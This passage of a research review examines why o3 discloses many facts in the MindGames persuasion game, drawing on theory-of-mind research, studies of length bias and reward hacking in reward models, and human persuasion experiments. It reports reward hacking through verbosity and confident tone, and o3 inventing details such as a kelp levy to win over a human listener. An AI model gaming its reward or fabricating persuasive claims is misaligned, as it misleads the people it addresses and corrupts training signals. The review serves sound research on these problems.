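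Finally, training towards openness might make a model reluctant to withhold information. Moore and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and the case for it rests on reasoning, not experiment. Developers generally want assistants to be forthcoming, but a persuader has to withhold the merits of the third proposal to win MindGames, so a model that had learned to share all the relevant information would be at a disadvantage. In the Revealed game about AI policy, o3 volunteers several times that proposal A raises public trust, which the bot seems to dislike, and insists that the rise is small. A persuader interested only in the bot's choice would have left that out, although conceding a weakness before the other side finds it is also an old debating tactic. The main problem with this explanation is that o3 succeeded in Revealed, where it usually withheld the harmful facts. It also invented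 sizes for effects that have none, which is hard to reconcile with a commitment to openness.

### Causes, cues and habits

Several of these explanations draw on an older contrast in psychology between causal and associative theory of mind. In 1992 Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued that our everyday understanding of minds resembles a scientific theory. Scientists explain falling bodies by gravity and the spread of disease by viruses, which people could not observe directly when they first proposed them. Similarly, people explain what others do by beliefs and desires. On this account, beliefs help cause behaviour as well as helping us predict it.

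Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, show why being able to predict what someone will do may not be enough to change it. Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He thinks it is in the north lot, but it has moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north just from knowing that he always goes where he last saw the truck. Suppose she wants him to find it. She may have noticed that he uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his using that door reliably predicts that he will go there. But if she urges him to use the south door, he will walk out of it and turn north, because he still thinks the truck is there. If she gets him to look out of the south window instead, he will see the truck.

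An action can be a good way to bring about an outcome even if it is a poor predictor of that outcome. Grace might want Harold to find the food truck in the south lot without their colleague Luke finding out. She could announce that there are free T-shirts in the lot, knowing that only Harold would want one. People don't normally find lunch by hearing about T-shirts, so a record of which events usually occur together would be unlikely to suggest this plan. Grace can think of it because she understands how people's beliefs and desires together determine where they go.

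The account also includes habit, which means repeating whatever has brought reward before, without predicting what will happen next. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she likes that, she may use the phrase more often without thinking about his mind. In Ho and colleagues' terms, a causal model can both predict events and select actions, while a predictive model can only do the first and a habit only the second, but a causal model takes more effort to use.

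The conjecture about o3 describes a habit, meaning a learned link between an action and a reward. This differs from associative theory of mind, which predicts behaviour from cues, and a speaker could have either without the other. A habit would explain how many facts o3 stated and why it kept stating them where they did harm. It can't explain how o3 chose different facts for different bots in Revealed, which takes at least some grasp of how a listener's values affect the listener's choice.

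Relying on habit would not set o3 apart from people. Ho and colleagues think that habits account for a large share of how people influence one another, and that people plan mostly when a goal or constraint is new to them. They list it as an open question how to tell whether a successful attempt to influence someone came from theory of mind or from habit.

### Do chimpanzees read minds or behaviour?

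Animal researchers have argued over a version of that question since the late 1970s. In experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter put food into one of two cups. The subordinate got a head start. It often went for the food if the dominant hadn't seen the experimenter place it, and held back more often if the dominant had. The subordinate seemed to understand that seeing leads to knowing.

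Povinelli and Vonk (2003) disagreed in *Chimpanzee minds*. They assumed that chimpanzees form general concepts of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what others will do. A subordinate could then follow the rule that a dominant chimpanzee who was present and facing the food will probably go after it. The subordinate would have to notice the same things to conclude that the dominant knows where the food is, so the extra thought about knowledge would have no detectable effect.

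The experimenters had also switched the dominants, so that one saw the food go in and another competed for it. Povinelli and Vonk replied that a chimpanzee could simply register which dominant had been present. They expected controls to follow one another "with no end in sight", because every test of this design uses some visible behaviour as the sign of a mental state, and the animal can respond to the behaviour alone.

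The philosopher Robert Lurz generalised the point. In a passage that appears in *Three Responses to the Logical Problem*, he writes that "every mindreading hypothesis has" a "complementary behavior-reading hypothesis". This second hypothesis supposes that the animal observes whatever it would need to observe to attribute the mental state, but predicts behaviour from that observation alone. According to a review of *Mindreading Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Lurz thought that all the existing work on apes, monkeys, dolphins and corvids could be read this way.

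Both sides of this argument looked for situations in which the two hypotheses predict different things. Povinelli and Vonk proposed giving a chimpanzee two buckets to put over her head, a blue one she can see out of and a red one she can't. She then meets people wearing these buckets for the first time and can beg one of them for food. If she chooses the person in blue, she can't be relying on how people in blue buckets usually behave, because she has never seen any before. She must have used her own experience to work out what the other person can see. Lurz turned to illusions, where the way a thing looks to another animal differs from the way it is.

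*Snipping or Editing?* describes Elliott Sober's proposal to compare performance across two tasks. Chimpanzees stealing food had preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. If they learned separately that being quiet helps and that staying out of sight helps, there is no reason to expect animals with one preference to be more likely to have the other. If both preferences come from understanding what a competitor can perceive, animals with one should be more likely to have the other.

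These proposals haven't settled the matter. Povinelli looked back on his book *Folk Physics for Apes* after twenty years and wrote that his early optimism about experiments "requires considerable dampening". Vonk (2020) says the field has moved towards crediting corvids and canids as well as chimpanzees, though some researchers are still sceptical.

### What new cases and interventions add

The animal debate also applies to language models, except that the MindGames bot has no mind to read. It has a list of values and a rule for adding them up. A persuader that worked out this rule would have a causal model of the bot without attributing any beliefs to it. A persuader can therefore understand causes without thinking in terms of mental states, and MindGames is mainly evidence about whether it understands causes.

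A set of associations can match a causal model on any fixed list of cases. At its simplest, the persuader memorises the answer to each one. MindGames has 3⁹ possible sets of effects, 27 sets of values and 126 ways of choosing which four facts the bot lacks, or about 67 million combinations before the solver discards the unsuitable ones. A persuader that looked up each answer in a table of these combinations would play perfectly without any understanding.

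A persuader could win every game without the table, knowing only what the bot likes and dislikes. It would state every effect of its own proposal that the bot would like, and every effect of the other two that the bot would dislike. Each of these facts raises the persuader's proposal in the bot's totals, lowers a rival, or changes nothing because the bot already knew it. No other selection of true facts could put the persuader's proposal further ahead of either rival, and every game has at least one selection that puts it ahead. A model could easily learn this rule from text, since it is ordinary salesmanship. The persuader can apply it directly from the screen in Revealed, but in Hidden it first has to ask what the bot likes and dislikes.

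This confirms Moore and colleagues' suspicion that a persuader could win in Revealed by matching likes to effects. It also means that a perfect score in Hidden would show that the persuader had learned to ask about values before talking, which could itself be a habit, and wouldn't prove that it had simulated the bot's choice.

Harootonian and colleagues give the same warning about their teaching task. A model whose choices fit the formula for an ideal teacher may have learned to map situations directly to good choices, without representing what the learner knows.

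New cases can separate a cue from the cause it normally accompanies. As long as Harold uses the south door only when he knows the truck is to the south, nobody can tell whether Grace bases her predictions on the door or on his belief. Sending him through that door with his belief unchanged separates the two. A comparable test in MindGames would alter one thing about the listener, such as a single value or known fact, and leave everything else as it was. A persuader with a causal model should then change exactly those parts of what it tells the listener that the alteration affects. One that relies on the topic, or on how such conversations usually go, should say the same things as before or change the wrong ones.

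The salesman's rule would pass a test that changes a value, because it uses only values. It would fail if the listener reacted differently to facts, for example by distrusting anyone who mentions only the advantages of their own proposal. Someone who understood why the rule had worked would recognize that it no longer worked in that case.

No finite series of such changes can prove that a persuader has a causal model, since it could have learned the right response to each of them too. This is a serious worry with language models, because their training text contains many stories about what people know and want, which makes it hard to be sure that a case is new to them. But explaining the persuader's success by learned associations requires another association for each unfamiliar change it handles correctly, while a causal model explains the same success without any addition.

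## Does training reward long, information-heavy answers?

According to the length-reward explanation, telling a lot brought o3 a higher score at some point in training. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect that training, but researchers have tested the reward models, judges and chatbots available to them, and since 2023 they have often found a preference for long answers. Some of the newest reward models have the opposite preference, at least in mathematics.

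### How length gets into a score

A reward model assigns scores so that σ(r(A) − r(B)) matches how often judges prefer answer A to answer B. The formula contains no term for length, but the score itself can. Suppose the reward model has learned

r = q + γ × w,

where q is the quality of the answer, w is its length in hundreds of words, and γ is the number of points that each extra hundred words brings. Let γ be 0.4, and take two equally good answers of 300 and 100 words. The longer one leads by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points, so it wins with a probability of σ(0.8), or 69%. If it were half a point worse than the short one, it would still lead by 0.3 and win 57% of the time. The short answer has to be 0.8 points better just to draw level.

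A reward model can learn to reward length even if the judges care only about content. Suppose each useful fact raises a judge's opinion of an answer by 0.1 points and takes 25 words to state. A reward of 0.1 per fact and a reward of 0.4 per hundred words then predict the same choices. The two would differ only on padded answers, which the judges may never have seen. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that many different reward functions fit the same preferences.

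The next step in training can enlarge a modest preference. Developers usually train the language model to raise its average score, minus β times a measure of how far it has moved from the original model, an objective that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

π₀ is the original model's probability of writing answer y to request x, and π is the trained model's. A lead of 0.8 points therefore multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.8/β). Suppose the original model writes the longer of the two answers above 20% of the time. After training with β = 0.5, it would do so 55% of the time, and with β = 0.2, 93% of the time. A reward model that favours the longer answer by only 69 to 31 can produce a language model that almost always writes it. Actual training doesn't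 fully reach this ideal solution, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues count verbosity among the surface features that a model can exploit to score higher without doing the task any better. They consider this the most common kind of reward hacking, their term for raising the score at the expense of what it should measure. Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't remove the problem, because the trained model then inherits the judge's preferences.

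Training can also lengthen answers even when nobody prefers long ones. Developers train reasoning models partly on problems whose answers a program can check, often with an algorithm called GRPO. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on AI-written code, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that GRPO "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)". The original version of GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over the answer's tokens, so each token gets a smaller penalty in a long wrong answer than in a short one. This would make a model wordier without rewarding it for stating more facts.

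### Words or content?

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that the gains in reward during preference training came largely from longer answers. They also tried a reward that measured only length. According to the summary in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this reproduced most of preference training's improvement over a model trained only to imitate example answers.

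Tests of chatbots had a similar weakness. AlpacaEval has a language model judge compare a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, and developers could raise a chatbot's win rate by making it write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a correction for this. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the chatbot and the difference in length, then estimates the win rate without the effect of length (*RainbowPO*, 2024). The correction raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, from about 0.94 to 0.98. But it doesn't remove the effect of length completely, since one model's corrected win rate in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still varied between 23% and 29% when it was asked for longer or shorter answers.

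None of this shows whether judges reward length or information, and the conjecture about o3 mentions both verbosity and "high information disclosure". *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides an answer's appeal into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which the paper estimates with conditional entropy, a statistical measure that usually rises with the number of words.

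In one experiment, GPT-4 compared variants of its own answers with the originals. Answers made of three copies of the original added no information and won less than half of the comparisons. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost, so length alone does not explain GPT-4's preferences. Answers written to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly won 66% of the time, while deliberately concise ones won 16%.

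The preference for longer answers also had a limit. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in five ranges of length and compared them with its usual answers of about 364 words. The win rate of the requested answers rose from 21% at 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913.

People judged much as GPT-4 did. Twenty-five professionals and researchers in the technology industry preferred the concise answers in 11% of comparisons and the detailed ones in 62%. The length correction moved GPT-4's figures to 35% and 54%, further from the human judgements than its uncorrected figures. Hu and colleagues object that such a correction removes something people value. Their objection is compatible with the correction's better agreement with Chatbot Arena, because that agreement concerns the ranking of many chatbots, whereas Hu and colleagues compared short and long versions of one chatbot's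 answers. Their results do mean that some of what researchers call length bias is an ordinary liking for fuller answers.

The same preference for long answers appears throughout training. In 14 widely used preference datasets, the answers that judges chose were generally longer than those they rejected. Ten reward models all scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, with the ordinary ones in between. Hu and colleagues also examined Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the reward model. The smallest model's average answer grew from 204 to 283 words and the largest model's from 184 to 267. Most of the improvement in win rate remained when the reference answers were of similar length, so the training did more than lengthen the answers.

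These results fit the information half of the conjecture better than the verbosity half. The short messages in MindGames left little room for a habit of writing at length, but a habit of supplying more relevant content could easily produce a list of effects. However, conditional entropy does not count facts, and the prompt for detailed answers asked for relevance as well as quantity. People asking for advice nearly always welcome a relevant fact, whereas in MindGames, describing the merits of the third proposal loses the game even though they are relevant.

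### The newer reward models

Since 2023, developers have tried to remove length preferences from reward models by choosing training data more carefully or by adjusting the scores afterwards. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* describes one such adjustment by Huang and colleagues, which raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. RewardBench tests how well reward models pick the better answer.

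*One Bias After Another* tested whether the preference for longer answers remains in five reward models, four of them recent and close to the state of the art. For each grade-school maths problem, a small Llama model attempted a solution 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt of similar length. The same model then expanded the correct one. A reward model succeeds if it scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length does not affect its scores, it should succeed equally often with the original and expanded versions of the correct solution.

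| Reward model | Success with the correct solution at about 171 words | Success with the expanded version, about 477 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions at ordinary lengths. It did well when the correct solutions were expanded only because it scored longer text higher, and it would presumably have favoured expanded wrong solutions just as much. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was longer. The AllenAI model then did little better than chance, though it had identified the same answer as correct in shorter form. The researchers conclude that attempts to remove the preference for length went too far and produced a preference for brevity.

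They supported this by finding a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates expanded from concise solutions, and removing it. The AllenAI model's success then rose from 56% to 76% with the expanded solutions and barely changed with the concise ones. So some difference between the two versions was lowering the score, but it may not have been length. The small model's expansions may have been laboured, and a good judge might reasonably mark them down for that.

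The reversal doesn't extend to all kinds of request. On RewardBench2, a broader set of questions and answers, all five reward models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations of 0.61 for the older model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer ones. Those figures mix answers to different questions, and the longer answers may have been better. In a fairer comparison of 64 answers to the same open-ended request, the correlation between length and reward was 0.17 for the older model, between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three Skywork models, and −0.06 for the AllenAI model.

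The newer reward models penalise long solutions to maths problems but, in three cases out of four, slightly favour long answers to open-ended requests. Persuading someone is more like answering an open-ended request. A weak preference for length can still matter, as the calculation with β showed, but given these results we can't safely assume that a recent language model learned from a reward that strongly favoured length.

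### When length is penalised

Developers can also subtract points for length directly. Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a small Llama model with GRPO, using one of the Skywork reward models. The reward was

R − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

where R is the reward model's score and λ is the size of the penalty. They ran the training four times with each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8.

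As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also distinguished correct answers from wrong ones less well. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

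When developers penalise one feature that raises the reward score, training can push the model towards another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Confidence was a likely replacement for length because a model can both shorten its answer and raise its score by leaving out hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, opening a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty made the reward models about 23 percentage points less likely, on average, to prefer it to a wrong answer.

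A persuader might respond to a length penalty in a similar way. If training rewarded facts and penalised words, it would favour short messages with many facts, which could easily fit within the limits of MindGames. The model would be brief but still indiscriminate about which facts it included. This prediction is based on the form of the reward, and Lamparth and colleagues did not observe it. They tracked length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but did not count facts or questions, and they trained only one small language model against one reward model.

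A reward model can still prefer longer answers after a correction that appears to remove the preference. Across answers to many different requests, the adjustment by Huang and colleagues reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among competing answers to the same request, which is the comparison that matters when a reward model picks a reply, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another, so researchers also have to look at what a language model writes after optimisation against the corrected reward. Of the 30 published works on correcting such biases that they surveyed, none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

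### Is o3 unusually wordy?

Reward models provide only indirect evidence about the chatbots that people use. Borisov and colleagues tested the chatbots themselves with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. The prompts are unclear or empty messages, simple factual questions, and requests for a single line of code. Each chatbot's overall score is its median excess length in characters for each kind of prompt, averaged across the three kinds.

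Scores for the 76 chatbots and settings tested ranged from 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but release date accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores (correlation 0.21). If preference training makes models wordier, the size of the effect evidently varies between models. Borisov and colleagues suggest that the differences come from how developers train the models to behave as assistants, but they did not vary the training.

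o3 scored 84, which made it the seventh least wordy of the 76. It used about half as many unnecessary characters as GPT-4o and far fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 540. To a simple factual question, it typically added 47 characters, less than a short sentence. This is awkward for the idea that training gave o3 a strong general taste for length.

o3's low YapBench score is weaker evidence against the idea that training rewarded information. YapBench counts characters, and a terse model can still state many facts when a task invites it. Its prompts also leave little to say. The question of who wrote *1984*, for example, needs only one fact. A model might well answer such questions briefly and still give nine reasons for a canteen plan. The low score rules out o3 being verbose on every task, but it doesn't show how o3 behaves when it has to argue for something.

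The unclear prompts are more relevant to the other half of the problem, that models often don't ask questions. The ideal reply to these prompts is often a short request for clarification. o3's replies exceeded the ideal length by about 97 characters, and GPT-5's by 273. Longer replies can still include a question, though. When somebody typed only "1", DeepSeek V3.2 considered asking what the person wanted, but then wrote in its reasoning, "Since the instruction is to be helpful, I'll assume the user wants information". It described the number one and ended by asking what the person would like to know.

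### Why a question can score badly

One would expect training that scores each reply by itself to produce that order, with information first and the question last. Adding a question after the information barely lowers the score, but a reply that only asks the question looks empty to the judge.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) give an example from programming in *CollabLLM*. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply contains a complete function, but it also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks which kind of tokens the user wants and how to handle errors. A language model judging helpfulness rated the complete function higher. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, because the function was wrong and the other reply contained no code. The reply that asked questions scored much higher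 than the function only when Wu and colleagues continued the conversation for two or three turns and scored the result.

They turned this into a training method. For each candidate reply, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average value of these continuations, where the value of a conversation is

task success − penalty for tokens + a judge's rating of the interaction.

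A question can now earn its reward through the better answer that follows, and an unnecessary lecture costs tokens.

Wu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way on programming conversations, then gave it questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
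| Llama before this training | 16% | 10% |
| Llama after this training | 53% | 28% |

The trained model asked questions far more often, both when it had reason to and when it had none. The increase was larger when it had reason to, widening the gap between the two columns from 7 to 25 percentage points. A persuader trained like this might still waste some of its eight messages on needless questions.

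In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, simulating later turns helped beyond the effect of rewarding interactivity. Their reward has three components, including a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation is. They tested a version that kept all three but did not simulate later turns, on a task where the model helps someone write a document. It did worse on quality, length and interactivity than the versions that simulated later turns.

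The trained model also told people less. In conversations about maths problems, its total output fell from about 3,400 tokens to 2,370, while the share of problems solved rose from 11% to 16.5%. Instructing the original model to ask questions helped much less, and one user of that version complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

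A change in what the reward measures can thus make a model ask more and write less, without anyone lowering the value of information. The usual focus on length bias misses this plausible source of too much telling, because a reward model with no preference for length could still train a language model to answer before it asks. CollabLLM doesn't show that single-reply rewards made GPT-4o or o3 less likely to ask questions, because Wu and colleagues trained a different model. o3 did ask the MindGames bot questions, so the account is most useful for explaining why they came so late in the published game.

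### From answering requests to persuading

All these studies concern replies to people who want a fact, a proof, a piece of code or help with a document. The person who asks also benefits from a full answer. In persuasion, one party instructs the model and another receives the message. If preference data include a request for persuasive writing, the judge is not the intended listener. The judge can see how much information the argument contains, but not whether it persuaded a particular listener with particular gaps in knowledge. That would seem to favour information-heavy arguments, though none of these studies measured this. Reward models fitted to listeners' actual changes of opinion exist, but they are a separate development from the training of general assistants.

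A habit learned from answering requests might carry over to persuasion because the same weights produce both kinds of text, but it might not, since language models adapt their style to the task and o3 gives short answers to short questions. Finding out would require counting facts and questions in persuasive conversations before and after preference training, which none of these studies did.

OpenAI has not published the preference data, reward models or any length penalties it used to train o3. Some of the open reward models in these tests favor longer answers and others favor shorter ones, to varying degrees, so they can't show how o3's training rewarded length. They make it plausible that a model like o3 would learn to associate information with reward, but whether o3 did is unknown.

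## Does the amount of information itself change people's minds?

If people change their minds more readily when they hear more facts, o3 could have learned this from training on what people write and prefer, which could also explain why it tells a lot. Whether o3 learned this is as hard to check as the rest of its training, but researchers have measured how people respond to talkative persuaders, both in MindGames and in much larger studies of political opinion.

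### o3 against people

Moore and colleagues then replaced the rational bot with human listeners. In their second experiment, they assigned each listener a set of values, such as liking public trust in AI and disliking fast development, and paid a dollar for each choice that best served those values. In the third, listeners acted on their own opinions, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The persuader was either o3 or another participant, and listeners found out which only afterwards.

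| Listener's values and condition | Wins, o3 | Wins, people | Facts stated per game, o3 | Facts stated per game, people | Games, o3 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned, Hidden | 51% | 34% | 4.4 | 1.9 | 43 and 44 |
| Assigned, Revealed | 66% | 35% | 3.7 | 1.7 | 35 and 62 |
| Own, Hidden | 43% | 37% | 5.1 | 2.6 | 23 and 57 |
| Own, Revealed | 94% | 54% | 4.9 | 1.8 | 18 and 48 |

o3 won more often than people in all four comparisons, though its lead is statistically significant only in Revealed. It stated roughly two to three times as many facts as people did. With listeners who had their own values, it asked 0.6 questions about the listener per Hidden game, compared with 1.3 for people. Telling a lot and asking little had lost nearly every Hidden game against the bot, and here it won about half of them. Moore and colleagues suggest that people tolerated the volume of information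 and that it may even have persuaded them.

These percentages come from few games; the 94%, for example, is 17 wins in 18. The researchers kept a game only if the listener's first choice, made before any message, was the best one under that listener's values. This removed 182 of the 366 finished games in the second experiment and 224 of 370 in the third, including three quarters of o3's games with listeners who had their own values.

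When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3's lead over people in Hidden became significant for listeners with their own values. But o3 no longer did significantly better in Revealed than in Hidden with these listeners, so the jump from 43% to 94% is weak evidence that o3 uses what it knows about a real person. The larger set of games is also flawed, because some of the restored listeners may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start.

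Moore and colleagues also had no control group of listeners whom nobody tried to persuade. They compare the win rates with 7.5%, the best that random telling achieves against the bot. People may change their choice for reasons of their own, so we don't know how many of these listeners would have switched after an unrelated conversation.

### The same messages, replayed to the bot

To test whether people responded to the facts alone, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have done in each of these games. They gave it the listener's values and starting knowledge, added every fact the persuader disclosed, and recorded its final choice. With assigned values, messages from o3 and from people would each have persuaded the bot in 2% of Hidden games. In Revealed games, o3's messages would have persuaded it 17% of the time, compared with 0% for people's.

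This comparison isolates how listeners differ in their response to the same facts. It doesn't exactly repeat the first experiment, because a persuader facing the bot would have received different answers and might have said different things. Across all games with assigned values, listeners chose the persuader's proposal about 45% of the time, and the bot would have chosen it about 4% of the time.

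The extra wins did not come from fooling people. Listeners and the bot chose differently in 39% of games. In 20%, the two choices were equally good on the facts the listener had heard. In the other 19%, the listener's choice was better once all nine facts were counted. The gap between 45% and 4% is about as large as that 39%, so nearly every disagreement must have gone the persuader's way. So in roughly half of the extra wins, the listener had no reason to prefer either option and went along with the persuader, while the bot would have stuck to its first favourite.

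That could be simple courtesy. The remaining wins need another explanation, and one published game suggests a possible one. In this game about ocean energy, the listener has their own values, and o3 argues that proposal B would strengthen marine ecosystems. When the listener asks how, o3 describes floating turbines whose frames act as artificial reefs, and a levy of 2% of revenue to restore kelp beds. None of these details come from the information provided in the game. The listener asks several more questions, including whether the plan is "completely victimless", gets an equally detailed answer each time, and chooses B.

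o3 made up these details, and they don't count as disclosures, but they are information in the everyday sense. The listener also did much of the work that the bot leaves to the persuader. By asking about ecosystems, the listener told o3 what mattered to them, without o3 having to ask.

### Did persuaders who said more win more?

If giving more information helped persuaders win these games, those who stated more facts should have won more often. Moore and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a win while holding the others fixed. The factors were the type of persuader, the condition, the number of distinct disclosures and the average length of the persuader's messages.

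The number of disclosures did not predict success. An increase of one standard deviation in disclosures multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.2 with assigned values and 1.1 with the listener's own values, but neither figure is distinguishable from no effect. Longer messages tended to succeed less often. With assigned values, an increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of winning by 0.39 (coefficient −0.943, p = 0.012). With the listener's own values, the coefficient was −0.591 and not significant (p = 0.127).

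This complicates the idea that o3 won people over by flooding them with information, but the regression can't settle the question, because o3 and long messages nearly always came together. o3 averaged about 250 characters per message, close to the limit of 300, while human persuaders averaged about 83. Separating the effect of o3 from the effect of length would require many people who write as much as o3, or games in which o3 writes as little as people do. Without such data, the estimates are unstable. Before the researchers added the two measures of volume, having o3 as the persuader multiplied the odds of a Hidden win by 2.1. Afterwards the figure was 9.4, but the penalty for length offset most of that, since o3's messages were nearly two standard deviations longer than people's.

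Winning may also shorten messages. In a canteen game that o3 won, the listener agreed to proposal B in the fifth reply, and o3 spent its last messages on thanks and good wishes. In another canteen game, the listener never gave in, and o3 kept writing nearly full-length arguments to the end. Averaging message length over the whole conversation would make long messages look harmful even if they had no effect on the listener.

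The null result for disclosures has a similar weakness. It covers nine facts that the researchers chose, but o3's messages to people contained many other claims. We need studies that count those claims to learn whether they persuade people.

### Eight ways to argue about politics

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest such study in *Science* in 2025. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants (42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once), all adults in the UK. In each persuasive conversation, one of 19 language models argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points on that scale.

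The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.3 points. A prompt to supply many facts and pieces of evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than any other. Two prompts did worse than the simplest one. One was to connect the case to the listener's moral values, and the other was to draw out the listener's views before arguing, which is known as deep canvassing.

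The poor result for deep canvassing matters here because that prompt comes closest to asking before telling, but it doesn't show that asking fails in general. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such techniques may work better when people use them than when machines do, for example if listeners find an AI less empathetic, and that a model that asks questions in its early turns has fewer left for arguments.

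Knowing more about the listener also helped little. In some conversations, the model or the reward model that chose its replies had the listener's starting opinion and the reasons they gave for it, and sometimes also their age, politics and other details. This added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. These details didn't include which facts the listener lacked, so they are only loosely comparable to the information in the Revealed condition. However, human persuaders in MindGames also gained almost nothing from seeing an assigned listener's knowledge and values. They won 35% of the time in Revealed and 34% in Hidden.

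Prompts that produced more fact-checkable claims were usually more persuasive. The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, although its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, and each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that companies had fully trained themselves.

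This last set of results is correlational. The study assigned prompts to models at random, so the advantage of the information prompt is an experimental finding. But a prompt changes more than the number of claims. A model told to supply evidence may also sound more confident, stay closer to the topic or write more. The study didn't vary the number of claims while keeping everything else the same.

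### What a reward for persuasion adds

The experiments with the persuasion reward model, which chose each reply by its predicted effect on the listener, allow a rough estimate of how much the extra claims contribute to persuasion. For openly available models, choosing replies this way added 2.32 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation. If each claim adds 0.30 points, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. For the companies' own models in the third experiment, the same method added 0.80 points and 0.32 claims, so the extra claims would account for about 12% of the gain.

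The figure of 0.30 comes from differences between prompts and may not apply to replies chosen under a single prompt. Still, the calculation suggests that the reward model mostly selected replies that were better in some other way, perhaps because they had more relevant claims or clearer explanations. Optimising for real changes of opinion increased the amount of information, as expected if information persuades, but only slightly.

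A simpler comparison also supports this. A fixed 200-word text by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. The text, which couldn't ask questions or respond to answers, therefore had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. The rest could come from adapting to the listener or from saying more, and the comparison can't separate these.

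### When the reliable facts run out

When models gave more information, it was also less accurate. A model with web search checked all the claims and rated 81% of them accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. The information prompt also lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The persuasion reward model lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in the openly available models.

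Across the study, the models made an average of 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16% of the claims were inaccurate. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers predicted would persuade best, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing claims uses up the facts it knows well and continues with weaker ones.

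False claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and persuasion did not increase. The rise was small, so this is not a strong test. Across the whole study, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

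A persuader rewarded for giving information would therefore have little reason to limit itself to facts it is sure of, unless something else in its training penalised errors. o3's invention of artificial reefs and a kelp levy is consistent with this, though it may have invented them only because the game gave it so little material.

### Debaters with a word limit

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments that came closer to varying the amount of information. They compared language models with human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, had paid time to research them, and earned more the better they did relative to the AI.

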